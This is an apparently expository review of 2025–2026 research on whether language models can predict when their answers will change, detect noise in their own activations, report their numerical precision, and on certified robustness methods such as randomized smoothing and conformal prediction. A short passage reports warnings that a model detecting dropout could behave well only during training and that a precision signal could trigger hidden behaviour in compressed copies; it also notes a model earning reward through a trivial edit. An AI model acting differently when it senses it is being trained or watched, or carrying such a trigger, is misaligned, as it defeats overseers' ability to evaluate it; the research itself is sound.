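*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compares what models report about their behavior with what they do. Its flip-prediction task runs a model on an original prompt and an edited version. The true label is "yes" if the model's most common answer differs between the two prompts and "no" otherwise. In a separate conversation, the model sees both prompts and predicts whether its answer would change. Coding tasks have no single final answer, so the question there is about a feature of the code, such as whether it contains an explicit loop.

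One test case is a school word problem that asks for the combined weight of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's weight. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. An edited version adds a note that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" is 497 pounds. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the note would not change their answers, and GPT-5.5 explained, "I would still use the relationship". With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10.

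Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction, which the benchmark counts as correct because the note changed the model's answer in only 3 of 10 runs. A label that compares majority answers can therefore mark an answer as stable even if three in ten users would get a different one.

When GPT-5.5 and Gemini solved the problem, they noticed the contradiction and usually followed the note instead of the arithmetic. When they predicted their answers, they worked out what a careful solver should do and assumed they would do it. Claude made a similar mistake with a problem about a jigsaw puzzle. When asked which part of the prompt most affected its answer, it chose an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation gave, but it had ignored that instruction in all five runs. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed its answer in all five.

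Only some of the benchmark's 17 edits are perturbations in the sense used here. A false hint that the answer is 42 leaves the correct answer the same, but an instruction to include a print statement should change the code. A high score would show that a model can predict the effects of edits in general, including edits that it should respond to.

#### The skill score

Six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predicted flips with an average accuracy of 76 percent. That number means little by itself. If a model changes its answer on only 5 percent of examples, it can score 95 percent by always predicting "no". Zeng and colleagues therefore define skill as

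$$\text{skill} = s - b$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $b$ is the score of the best predictor that gives the same response every time. For yes-or-no questions, this predictor always gives the more common label. For questions about probabilities, it always gives the average. A skill of 0 means that the model's reports are no more accurate than the base rate alone.

The highest possible skill is $1-b$, which is usually well below 1. Over the benchmark's nine tasks, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 0.702 and a skill of 0.108. The difference between them is $b$, 0.594, so perfect self-reports would have had a skill of only 0.406.

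A warning can be useful even when its skill is negative. Suppose 5 of 100 answers flip, and the model warns about 20 answers, including all 5. It is right on 85 of the 100, while always predicting "no" is right on 95, so its skill is −0.10. But the warnings have an AUROC of 0.92, and an operator who can recheck 20 answers could use them to cover every answer that flips.

Run-to-run variation also limits the scores. Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt only once when they compared 18 models, to save money. They set the temperature to zero, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models always use a temperature of 1. Some of the flips recorded for those models will therefore be due to chance, and even a model with perfect self-knowledge could not predict which ones. Running each prompt more times made little difference to the overall skill of Llama-3.1 8B, but that model ran at temperature zero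 by default.

#### Results for 18 models

The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 over the nine tasks. Llama-3.3 70B had 0.056 and Llama-3.1 8B had −0.007. The other tasks include predicting one's full output, estimating one's chance of being right and choosing which of three edits is most likely to cause a flip. On flip prediction, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several of the most generally capable ones. Extended reasoning raised skill in some model families and lowered it in others.

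The computation required is another obstacle to using such predictions to flag unstable answers. The model has to read both the original and the edited prompt, so a prediction takes about as much computation as running the edited prompt and looking at the answer. Self-prediction would save computation only if one question could cover many edits at once, for example "Would rewording this question change your answer?"

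### Does training help?

Zeng and colleagues also trained three open models with reinforcement learning. They built the training questions from roughly 100 public datasets, none of which appear in the benchmark. Another language model proposed edits, the model being trained answered both versions, and the observed result became the label. The model earned up to 1 point for the accuracy of its self-report and 0.5 points for following the required format.

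Average skill rose in all three models. The table shows skill before and after training on all the tasks together. The third column is an average calculated from Zeng and colleagues' results for each task. It leaves out the two tasks for which they set $b$ to zero, which were writing out the full predicted output and proposing an edit that would cause a flip.

| Model | All nine tasks | Seven tasks with a base rate | "Will this edit change your answer?" | "How likely is this edit to change it?" |
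|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.007 → 0.092 | −0.104 → 0.000 | −0.107 → −0.003 | −0.110 → −0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.108 → 0.120 | −0.013 → −0.002 | −0.068 → −0.089 | −0.069 → −0.073 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.080 → 0.127 | −0.027 → −0.001 | 0.082 → −0.027 | −0.048 → −0.040 |

The positive averages after training come entirely from the two tasks that have no base rate for comparison. On the other seven tasks, the trained models did no better on average than a predictor that always gives the same response. GPT-OSS had some skill at flip prediction before training but none afterward.

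One of the two tasks that produce the gains is to propose an edit that would change the model's answer. This requires little self-knowledge, because the model can turn the question into a different one, and anyone could predict that the answer will then change. GPT-OSS, for example, earned nearly the full reward by replacing "first" with "second" in a question about an art society's first annual exhibition.

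Part of the improvement came from giving readable answers more often. Before training, GPT-OSS often used up its token limit while reasoning and never gave a readable answer, which earned it the worst possible score. Zeng and colleagues split the gain in raw scores between readability and accuracy. Accuracy accounted for 38 percent of the gain in GPT-OSS, 45 percent in Llama and 88 percent in Qwen, which gained the least.

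The training data may partly explain the weak results on flips. Zeng and colleagues balanced Llama's training examples to 42.5 percent flips and 57.5 percent non-flips. A model that learns this rate will predict too many flips where they are rarer.

#### Access to its own workings

A model could predict when its answer will flip by using information about its own computation that nobody else has, which researchers call privileged access. It could also use general knowledge about how language models behave, which another model would have too. Researchers can tell these apart by comparing the model's predictions of its own flips with another model's predictions of the same flips. If the model has privileged access, it should predict them better than another equally capable model does.

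Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate flip rates, then compared how well each model predicted its own behavior and another model's. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. When Qwen was paired with GPT-OSS, each model predicted its own behavior better than the other did. On Qwen's behavior, Qwen scored 0.129 and GPT-OSS scored 0.067. On GPT-OSS's behavior, GPT-OSS scored 0.125 and Qwen scored 0.085. The Llama result doesn't rule out privileged access, because Qwen was the stronger predictor from the start and its general ability could have outweighed any advantage Llama had. But training could improve the estimates without privileged access, and Zeng and colleagues don't claim that the models have it.

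### Noticing noise in the computation

Adding noise to a model's activations doesn't change the text of the prompt, so the model can't learn about the noise from that text. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at the AI safety organization LawZero (2026) used this fact to test eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters.

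In one experiment, researchers showed each model two sentences and disturbed its activations while it processed one of them. In some trials they used dropout, setting a random share of the values to zero and enlarging the rest to compensate. In others they added Gaussian noise. They then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. Once the noise was strong enough, every model answered correctly at least about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and most reached 100 percent.

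A simpler explanation is that noise draws a model toward the disturbed sentence whatever the question is. To test this, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences and asked an unrelated question, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer only half the time, so a model that always chose it would score 50 percent. Over a range of noise strengths at which the models could locate the disturbed sentence, they still answered at least 95 percent of these unrelated questions correctly.

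A tendency to pick the less probable sentence also doesn't seem to explain the results, because in most models noise in the second sentence made its words more probable. The announcement that a disturbance was coming didn't explain the results either, as tests without it showed.

#### One sentence at a time

A deployed model has no undisturbed copy for comparison, so it is more relevant to test whether a model can detect noise without one, which is harder. Fornasiere and colleagues showed each model a single sentence and asked whether a perturbation had been applied. Without noise, no model answered yes more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the strongest perturbations tested, most models answered yes at least 66.0 percent of the time for dropout and 95.9 percent for Gaussian noise. Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B answered yes less often.

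When asked under noise whether an English sentence was in French, no model said yes more than 17.1 percent of the time, and six of the eight said yes at most 6.4 percent of the time, which suggests that noise doesn't just make models say yes more often.

If noise rarely affects a model's answers, even a modest false alarm rate can make most of its alarms wrong. Suppose noise affects 1 percent of the answers, and the model detects 95.9 percent of those cases but raises a false alarm on 12.6 percent of the others. Only about 7 percent of its alarms would be correct.

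A model's reluctance to say "yes" can also skew its verbal reports. Olmo located noise very accurately when it had two sentences to compare, but rarely reported noise when shown only one. Fornasiere and colleagues traced much of this gap to a training stage that used comparisons between preferred and rejected answers. After that stage, Olmo also answered "no" more often when asked whether a hidden coin toss had come up heads. The stage had made it more reluctant to say "yes" when unsure, without making it less sensitive to noise. Training for something else can therefore shift the threshold for saying "yes", whereas a threshold on a numerical score is easy to adjust.

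#### Strong noise and weak noise

The noise in these experiments was strong. Qwen3-32B began to locate dropout only when more than 18 percent of the values were set to zero. Rounding differences are far smaller, although they can decide a near-tie between two tokens, as happened with the Feynman prompt. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can notice the kind of noise that makes hosted services give different answers to the same input.

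The comprehension questions also show that a model can detect noise while its answers stay correct. If it had reported every disturbance, it would have flagged many correct answers. Those questions were very easy, and the same noise might well cause errors on harder ones. To flag only the answers at risk, the model would need to identify which questions are hard for it under that noise, and nobody tested whether it can.

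### Is this introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that experiments on this question have shown less than the researchers who ran them suggest. To introspect in the paper's strong sense, a model must use information about its internal state that the input doesn't provide, and it must represent that state as its own, for example as "my normal processing was manipulated".

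The second condition is hard to test from a model's answers alone. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. Such a program could reliably detect interventions without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

Singh and colleagues' main experiment revisits a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector representing a concept to Claude's activations and asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. Claude sometimes did, with few false alarms. But in that design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept.

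When given only the options "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the pattern found in Claude, but both also frequently labeled strange prompts as injected thoughts. When given a third option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect general anomaly detection, but they don't conclude that models lack introspection. They expect that training could teach a model to distinguish injected thoughts from prompt manipulation.

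#### Does the criticism apply to random noise?

Singh and colleagues tested concept vectors, which push a model toward related words. The LawZero experiments used random noise, which has no such meaning, and they meet the condition that the input must not give the answer away. But a model could locate a noisy sentence, or report noise in a single sentence, with only a general sense that something is odd.

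Noticing that something is odd would not be enough to tell dropout from Gaussian noise, since both are odd. Most of the eight models couldn't consistently tell them apart without examples, but Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved as either kind of noise grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward the word "dropout", so it correctly named Gaussian noise in only 4.4 percent of trials at the lowest strength and 14.5 percent at the highest. With the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it had no strong bias and correctly named Gaussian noise in up to 86.7 percent of trials. None of 50 control pairs, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

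This is good evidence that two models connect a difference in their activations with the meaning of the words that describe it. But it doesn't meet the stricter condition, because a model could recognize the signature of each kind of noise without representing it as a fact about itself.

When a model's report is used to flag unstable answers, false alarms matter more than the philosophical question. An anomaly detector is useful for this if anomalies and unstable answers occur together. Fornasiere and colleagues measured false detections mainly on ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, but in Singh and colleagues' test, strange prompts caused false reports in otherwise successful models. Real users also send strange prompts, so the 12.6 percent limit on false detections may not hold in deployment.

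### A built-in sense of precision

Engineers can add a component that measures weak noise instead of relying on the model to notice it. In *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, Dai and Fan (2026) of Stanford did this for numerical precision, the number of digits a model uses for its weights and arithmetic. They tested nine formats, from 32-bit floating point down to 2-bit integers.

Unmodified models can't report which numerical format they are running in. Qwen3-1.7B was right in 11.5 percent of trials, about the rate expected from guessing among nine options. The three most precise formats are especially hard to tell apart because the model's weights are identical in all of them and only the arithmetic differs. In the two 16-bit formats, the model's internal states differ from those in the 32-bit format by less than 1 percent.

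#### How it works

The added parts turn rounding into a readable signal:

1. Dai and Fan place a special token near the start of every conversation. They choose the numbers in its embedding so that each format rounds them differently. For example, 1.001953125 fits exactly into the 32-bit format and one of the 16-bit formats, but the other 16-bit format, bf16, rounds it to 1. The rounding of the row and of the arithmetic that follows produces a different pattern in each of the nine formats.
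2. An added attention head in an early layer looks only at this token. It copies the pattern, as one of nine clean codes, to every later position in the conversation.
3. In each later layer, 256 added neurons learn to turn the code into words when someone asks about precision.

Only these neurons need training. In half of the training examples, Dai and Fan ran the model in one format but gave it the code for another, and the correct answer was the format the code stood for. This forced the neurons to use the code instead of accidental traces of rounding elsewhere in the model. Those traces differ between the training software and the software people actually use.

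The modified Qwen3-1.7B named its format correctly in 3,125 of 3,128 trials (99.9 percent), and Llama-3.2 3B in 3,095 (98.9 percent). In these trials, the models chose among nine labels for new questions in six languages. When they answered freely, Qwen was right 86 percent of the time and Llama 99 percent. Nearly all of Qwen's failures were answers that named no format. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark didn't change significantly.

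The reports depend on the added signal. When Dai and Fan removed the code but left the token in place, correct answers fell from 216 of 216 to 71 in a second trained version of Qwen. When they substituted the code of another format, the models named that format in 86 to 87 percent of trials, excluding the 2-bit format. Neurons trained without the token or the attention head reached only 61 percent and couldn't separate the four finest formats.

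#### Where it fails

Many of the model files that people download mix several precisions. llama.cpp, the software Dai and Fan used, produces such mixtures by default for formats of 5 bits and below. The early layers then run at a different precision from the special token, so the code matches none of the nine that the neurons learned. The trained models misnamed most mixtures. For Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit mixture, one trained version of Qwen answered "q4_K", which is close, and another answered "bf16", a 16-bit format. The second answer would falsely reassure a user who wanted to know whether compression had degraded the model.

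The models were also right in only 44 to 78 percent of trials on three other hardware and software setups, because each setup rounds differently. Training one version of Qwen on codes from two of these setups raised its accuracy on them to 100 and 97 percent. The model's report doesn't warn the user when the model can't reliably detect the format. If the special token is missing, the model still names a format, usually the wrong one.

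Dai and Fan stress that their models have no information about how a format degrades their performance. A model that reports 4-bit precision can't identify which tasks it still does well at 4 bits. They contrast this with a dizzy person, who feels dizzy and also knows not to drive.

Within one deployment, the report can't show which answers are unstable, because every answer comes from the same format and would get the same warning, whether it is a near-tie or completely secure. The operator would also have to measure how often answers of each kind change in that format. Most of the useful information would come from those measurements, and an operator who already knows the format can make them without giving the model a new sense. The sense helps when the settings misstate the format, as on one Apple backend where a file labeled as 32-bit actually runs in half precision.

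These abilities also carry risks. Developers sometimes use dropout in training but rarely in deployment, so Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model able to detect dropout could behave well only in training. Dai and Fan note that someone could use their signal to trigger hidden behavior in compressed copies of a model.

### Training confidence to fall where answers are unstable

The remaining approach is to train a model's confidence directly, with a target that reflects how its answers change under perturbation. Ordinary calibration isn't enough, because a model that is always right on the original wording and always states 100 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, even if every paraphrase would change its answer.

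The flip rate is one such target. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the model states a probability $r$ that an edit will change its answer and receives a score of $1-(r-g)^2$, where $g$ is the observed flip rate. Stating the true probability maximizes its expected score.

Suppose the answers to half of all questions never flip, the answers to the other half flip 60 percent of the time, and each label comes from a single comparison. A model that always predicts a flip probability of 0 scores 0.70 on average. One that always predicts the overall rate of 0.3 scores 0.79, and one that correctly predicts 0 for the stable questions and 0.6 for the fragile ones scores 0.88. So a model can get half of the available improvement just by learning its overall flip rate.

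When Zeng and colleagues trained models only on this task, skill rose from −0.110 to −0.014 in Llama, from −0.069 to −0.025 in Qwen and from −0.048 to 0.006 in GPT-OSS. All three ended close to zero, which a model can reach by stating the average every time, so training seems to have taught them little more than that. Better formatting may also account for some of the rise. Training made the stated probabilities less wrong, but there is little sign that they distinguish fragile answers from stable ones.

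#### The Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment score

Hiremath and Hiremath propose to train the probabilities themselves instead of a statement in words. Their Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment score is the quantity $S-\lambda H$ from the first section, the average sensitivity minus a multiple of the entropy. Training penalizes it only when it is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\; S(x) - \lambda H(x))\big]$$

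A model can reduce this penalty by becoming more stable or by spreading its probability over more answers on inputs where it is unstable. It could also give every answer the same probability on every input, which makes $S$ zero and removes the penalty. Training therefore keeps the usual penalty for wrong answers and adds a term for consistency between original and perturbed inputs.

Hiremath and Hiremath say that the score predicts failures more reliably than entropy or agreement among repeated answers. They describe experiments on question answering, natural language inference and adversarial classification, but their abstract and list of contributions give no measured results.

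They also present a theorem that would justify the training objective. It can be written as

$$R_{\text{worst}}(x) \le R(x) + L\,\big(S(x)-\lambda H(x)\big) + \kappa(x)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the error rate that the model's own probabilities imply for input $x$, and $R_{\text{worst}}(x)$ is the highest such rate among the allowed copies of $x$. The constant $L$ equals 1 if $S$ uses total variation and answers are scored only as right or wrong. $\kappa(x)$ is zero unless the model's probabilities imply fewer errors than the best possible predictor would make.

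The bound doesn't follow from the proof. The proof starts with the largest change in the model's probabilities over all allowed copies, then replaces it with the average change $S$. An average can't exceed the maximum, as Hiremath and Hiremath note elsewhere, so this replacement can make the upper bound too low.

The theorem's bound fails in a small example. A question has one certain answer, "yes". The model gives "yes" a probability of 100 percent under the original wording and under 99 of 100 equally likely paraphrases. Under the remaining paraphrase, it gives "yes" and "no" 50 percent each. $R$, $H$ and $\kappa$ are all zero, and the average total variation is 0.5/100 = 0.005. The theorem therefore bounds the worst error rate at 0.005, but the error rate under the remaining paraphrase is 0.5.

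Subtracting $\lambda H$ causes a separate problem. A model that gives heads a 50 percent probability under every phrasing has an $R$ of 0.5, an $S$ of zero, and a worst error rate of 0.5. For any positive $\lambda$, the theorem would put that error rate below 0.5, which contradicts its actual value.

A correct version drops the entropy term and keeps the maximum:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(x) \le R(x) + L \max_{x'} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

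For total variation and right-or-wrong scoring, this holds with $L=1$. But a system that tries only a few paraphrases can't compute the maximum over all paraphrases. Because $R$ comes from the model's own probabilities, a model that confidently gives the same wrong answer to every copy has an $R$ of zero and still satisfies the bound.

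## What can be guaranteed, and does the guarantee hold against an attacker?

Some systems can prove that no input change below a certain size will alter their answer, even if an attacker chooses the change. But the proven sizes are small, the method works mainly for systems that pick from a fixed list of answers, and the answer can still be wrong. Weaker guarantees are easier to obtain or cover more kinds of change, but they hold only on average, so an attacker can look for individual cases where the system fails.

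### Randomized smoothing

A system that tries ten altered copies of its input can't rule out that an eleventh would flip the answer. Randomized smoothing can rule this out for all changes up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form, building on two earlier papers. It turns any image classifier into a "smoothed" one:

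1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel value.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the votes for each class.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or abstain if the vote is too close.

A statistical test decides what counts as too close. Suppose the top two classes get 60 and 40 votes. If both were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability of about 0.057. This two-sided p-value is above 0.05, so a system using the 5 percent level abstains. At 61 votes to 39, the p-value is 0.035 and the system answers. Cohen and colleagues used a stricter level of 0.1 percent, which requires at least 67 of the 100 votes.

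With more copies of each picture, the system can settle closer votes, so it abstains less often. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it abstained on 12 percent of pictures with 100 copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. The test limits only the chance of naming the wrong winner of the vote, so a correctly named winner can still be the wrong category for the picture.

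#### The certified radius

The votes also show how far the picture can change before a different class could win. This distance is the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\underline{p}$ is a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $\underline{p}$ is 0.90, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. If $\underline{p}$ is 0.5 or less, there is no certificate.

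The formula holds because changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds overlap. We know that at least 90 percent of the old cloud gets the winning class, but not where the other 10 percent lies. In the worst case, it all lies beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the change, 1.28 standard deviations from the original picture. After a change of length $d$, the winning class therefore keeps a share of at least

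$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the input changes by a length of 0.2, the winning class is still guaranteed at least 68 percent of the votes. At 0.32 the guaranteed share falls to 50 percent, and another class could win. The argument makes no assumption about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size, and the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes alone can't guarantee the result for larger changes.

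The certificate applies only to the smoothed system, so the original classifier, run once without noise, may still change its answer within the radius. The radius may also be too large if the noisy sample was unrepresentative. Cohen and colleagues set the chance of this at 0.1 percent.

#### How large is the radius?

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.32 allows a single value to change by about 82 of its 255 brightness levels if no other value changes. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel color picture, each can change by only about a fifth of a level.

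Brightening every value by 5 percent of the scale moves such a picture a distance of 19, about 60 times the radius, so the small exposure changes that Jung and colleagues tested lie far outside it. A certificate covers only the kind and size of change in its mathematical model. For smoothing with Gaussian noise, this excludes many harmless changes that cameras produce.

Guaranteeing a larger radius requires running the classifier on more noisy copies. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and every noisy copy gets the same class. At 99.9 percent confidence, the radius is 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture.

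Engineers can also increase $\sigma$, but stronger noise makes pictures harder to recognize. In the 2019 experiments, the best system for a radius of 0.5 classified 67 percent of pictures correctly and certified 49 percent as both correct and stable. For a radius of 2, the figures were 57 and 19 percent.

### Where certification stands

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives ImageNet figures for two smoothed classifiers. One is ResNet-50, the older type of network that Cohen and colleagues used. The other is a vision transformer that receives each picture after another model has removed most of the added noise. The table gives percentages of all pictures.

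| Radius | ResNet-50: certified | ResNet-50: certified and correct | Transformer: certified | Transformer: certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64.9 | 53.6 | 79.0 | 55.2 |
| 0.50 | 54.7 | 47.6 | 68.4 | 51.6 |
| 0.75 | 45.5 | 41.1 | 59.8 | 48.2 |

At a radius of 0.25, 30 percent of the transformer's certified answers were wrong. A certificate proves only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified if it is stable. The transformer also certified 14 percentage points more of the pictures than ResNet-50 did at this radius, but nearly all the additional certificates went to wrong answers.

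Some networks are designed so that an input change of length $d$ can reduce the top answer's lead by at most $L \times d$, for a known constant $L$. Engineers do this by limiting how much each layer can stretch distances. If the lead is $m$, no input change shorter than $m/L$ can alter the answer. Checking this takes one run of the network, but the limit makes the network less capable. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparison, the best such network gave certified, correct answers for 41.2 percent of inputs at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1 percent for the smoothed ResNet-50.

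*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these networks, distinguishes robustness from certifiability, which people often confuse. A model is robust if small changes leave its output the same, and certifiable if a computation can establish this. If its top scores are only slightly higher than the next highest, a network can be easy to certify and still not robust.

Certificates can also understate how large a change an answer can withstand. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports that, for networks that predict numbers, the radius found by searching for a harmful change averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. For classifiers, the true radius is often at least twice the certified one. A system that flagged every answer without a certificate would therefore flag many stable answers.

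#### Cheaper certificates

Smoothing is hard to use in practice mainly because it needs so many runs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the model's output probabilities in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They report that this reduces the computation per picture by a factor of nearly ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

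Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step to a single noisy run but accept a weaker guarantee. They first run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabeled inputs. The single-run test can only go wrong on inputs that fail the full certificate, so they choose the lowest confidence threshold at which it rarely approves such inputs. For each new input, the system adds noise to one copy and approves the answer if the model's confidence is above the threshold. On average, at most 5 percent of future inputs will be approved even though a change within the radius has flipped the answer.

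With a radius of 0.14, the faster test approved 56.1 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 70.1 percent for the full certificate. The false approval rate was 2.3 percent. The total fell from 2,000 runs to 51, including the 50 the system needed to choose its answer by vote.

The 5 percent limit is a share of all inputs, so it is weak when the test approves few of them. In an experiment on news articles with up to five inserted tokens, the test approved only 4.5 percent of the articles, so the guarantee would have held even if every approval had been false. The test falsely approved 3.3 percent of all articles. The limit is also an average over all kinds of input, so it can fail for a particular class. It also assumes that future inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

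### Text

Text is discrete, so smoothing it requires a different kind of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random tokens and takes a vote over a classifier's predictions on the fragments that remain.

Deletion works because two similar texts often leave the same fragment. Suppose the system deletes each token with a probability of 90 percent, and someone has replaced one token. In 90 percent of cases, deletion removes the replaced token and leaves the same fragment as the original text would. The replacement can therefore shift the vote by at most 10 percentage points. With $r$ replaced tokens, the maximum shift is $1 - 0.9^r$. If at least 95 percent of fragments get the winning class, five replacements can lower this to 54 percent at worst, so the class keeps its majority and the answer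 doesn't change. Six could lower it to 48 percent, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this type of certificate on a RoBERTa model that sorts news articles into four topics. The model was provably stable against one inserted token on 89.3 percent of articles, against three on 61.8 percent, and against five on 14.6 percent.

Huang and colleagues delete a larger share of tokens from longer texts, which can usually lose more without becoming unrecognizable. Across four tasks, including spam detection, this raised the average number of edits covered by the certificate by more than 50 percent over earlier methods. They also report that the typical number of text variants covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A few more edits can account for growth that large. In a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, going from five replacements to ten multiplies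 the number of variants by about 10³⁰.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Inserting "not" is a single edit that can reverse the correct answer, yet a certificate that covers it proves that the system's answer would stay the same. A harmless paraphrase may change twenty words and fall outside every certificate.

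Free-text answers are even harder to certify. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) is about tampered training data, but it describes two difficulties that also apply here. Changing one token of a reply changes the probabilities of all later tokens, and a classification certificate counts any changed token as a failure, even when the new reply is just as good.

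*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) therefore uses weaker certificates, which allow a language model to fail on up to 10 percent of the perturbed versions of a prompt. Unmodified models met this standard on some tasks, but only to a limited extent.

### Bounding the chance of a change

If a guarantee may allow some failures, it can cover changes that have no simple distance, such as a new job or a translated prompt. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, define a model's responsiveness at input $x$ as

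$$\rho(x) = \Pr\big[f(x') \in \hat{Y}\big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x'$ is a randomly changed version of $x$, and $\hat{Y}$ is a set of outputs of interest. If $\hat{Y}$ contains every answer except the current one, $\rho$ is the chance of a flip.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on commercial models. The tester specifies which changes are possible, draws a random sample of them, runs the model on each and calculates an upper limit for $\rho$. The statistics are the same as when no altered copy flips the answer, except that they allow for some flips. For example, one flip in 100 samples gives an upper limit of 4.7 percent with 95 percent confidence.

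The main advance is that testers can describe changes in which some features stay fixed, others move in only one direction, and some are linked to each other. In a test of models that predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again, age stayed fixed and the number of earlier arrests could only fall. If the number of arrests fell to zero, the number of earlier felonies had to be zero too.

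This test was for answers that change too rarely. For 17.3 percent of the people the model predicted would be arrested again, a permitted change had less than a 1 percent chance of altering the prediction. Even clearing their criminal record made almost no difference, because the model relied heavily on age at release and past drug use. A system that flags only unstable answers would have flagged none of these predictions.

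The guarantee depends on how the possible changes are described. Cheon and colleagues also selected a model for detecting automated accounts on Twitter. None of its predictions could be manipulated under a simplified description of what an account's owner could change, but 57.1 percent could under the accurate description. The upper limit was valid in both cases, but with the simplified description it applied to the wrong set of changes. Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test with every plausible description.

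The same method can compare language models. On a safety benchmark, OLMo 2 7B complied with 22.7 percent of harmful requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 27.7 percent, so OLMo looked safer. When the requests contained misspellings, OLMo's rate rose by 31.7 percentage points and Llama's fell by 1.9.

### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, a system returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. A set with several answers can serve as a flag that the system is uncertain.

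Suppose an operator has 99 examples with known answers. The model gives each correct answer a score, such as its probability, and the operator uses the tenth-lowest score as a threshold. For a new input, the system returns every answer that scores at or above the threshold. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, its correct answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks among the lowest ten, so the returned answers include the correct one at least 90 percent of the time.

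This argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new example with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities. Noise that appears only once the system is in use breaks this condition. If the operator collected sharp pictures and the camera lens is now dirty, correct answers may get lower scores, so that fewer than 90 percent of the sets contain them.

One remedy is to assume the worst permitted change when setting the threshold. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks with a built-in limit on how much a change in the input can change the output. If no permitted change can lower a score by more than 0.05, the operator can lower a threshold of 0.30 to 0.25, and the 90 percent guarantee holds again. The sets become larger, so the system flags more inputs.

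*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses smoothing instead, with one noisy copy per input. Earlier methods ensure that if the prediction set for a clean input contains the correct answer, the set for the altered input does too. With a single copy, this is true only on average over the random noise, so the guarantee would fail if an attacker could predict the noise.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, deliberately alter the calibration examples. Stronger alterations make the prediction sets contain the correct answer more often under attack, so an operator can choose a strength that keeps coverage near its target over a range of attacks. The operator still needs some idea of how strong the attacks will be.

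The 90 percent is an average over all inputs. Sets with a single answer aren't guaranteed to be right 90 percent of the time, although a user who sees only one answer may well assume they are.

### From random noise to an attacker

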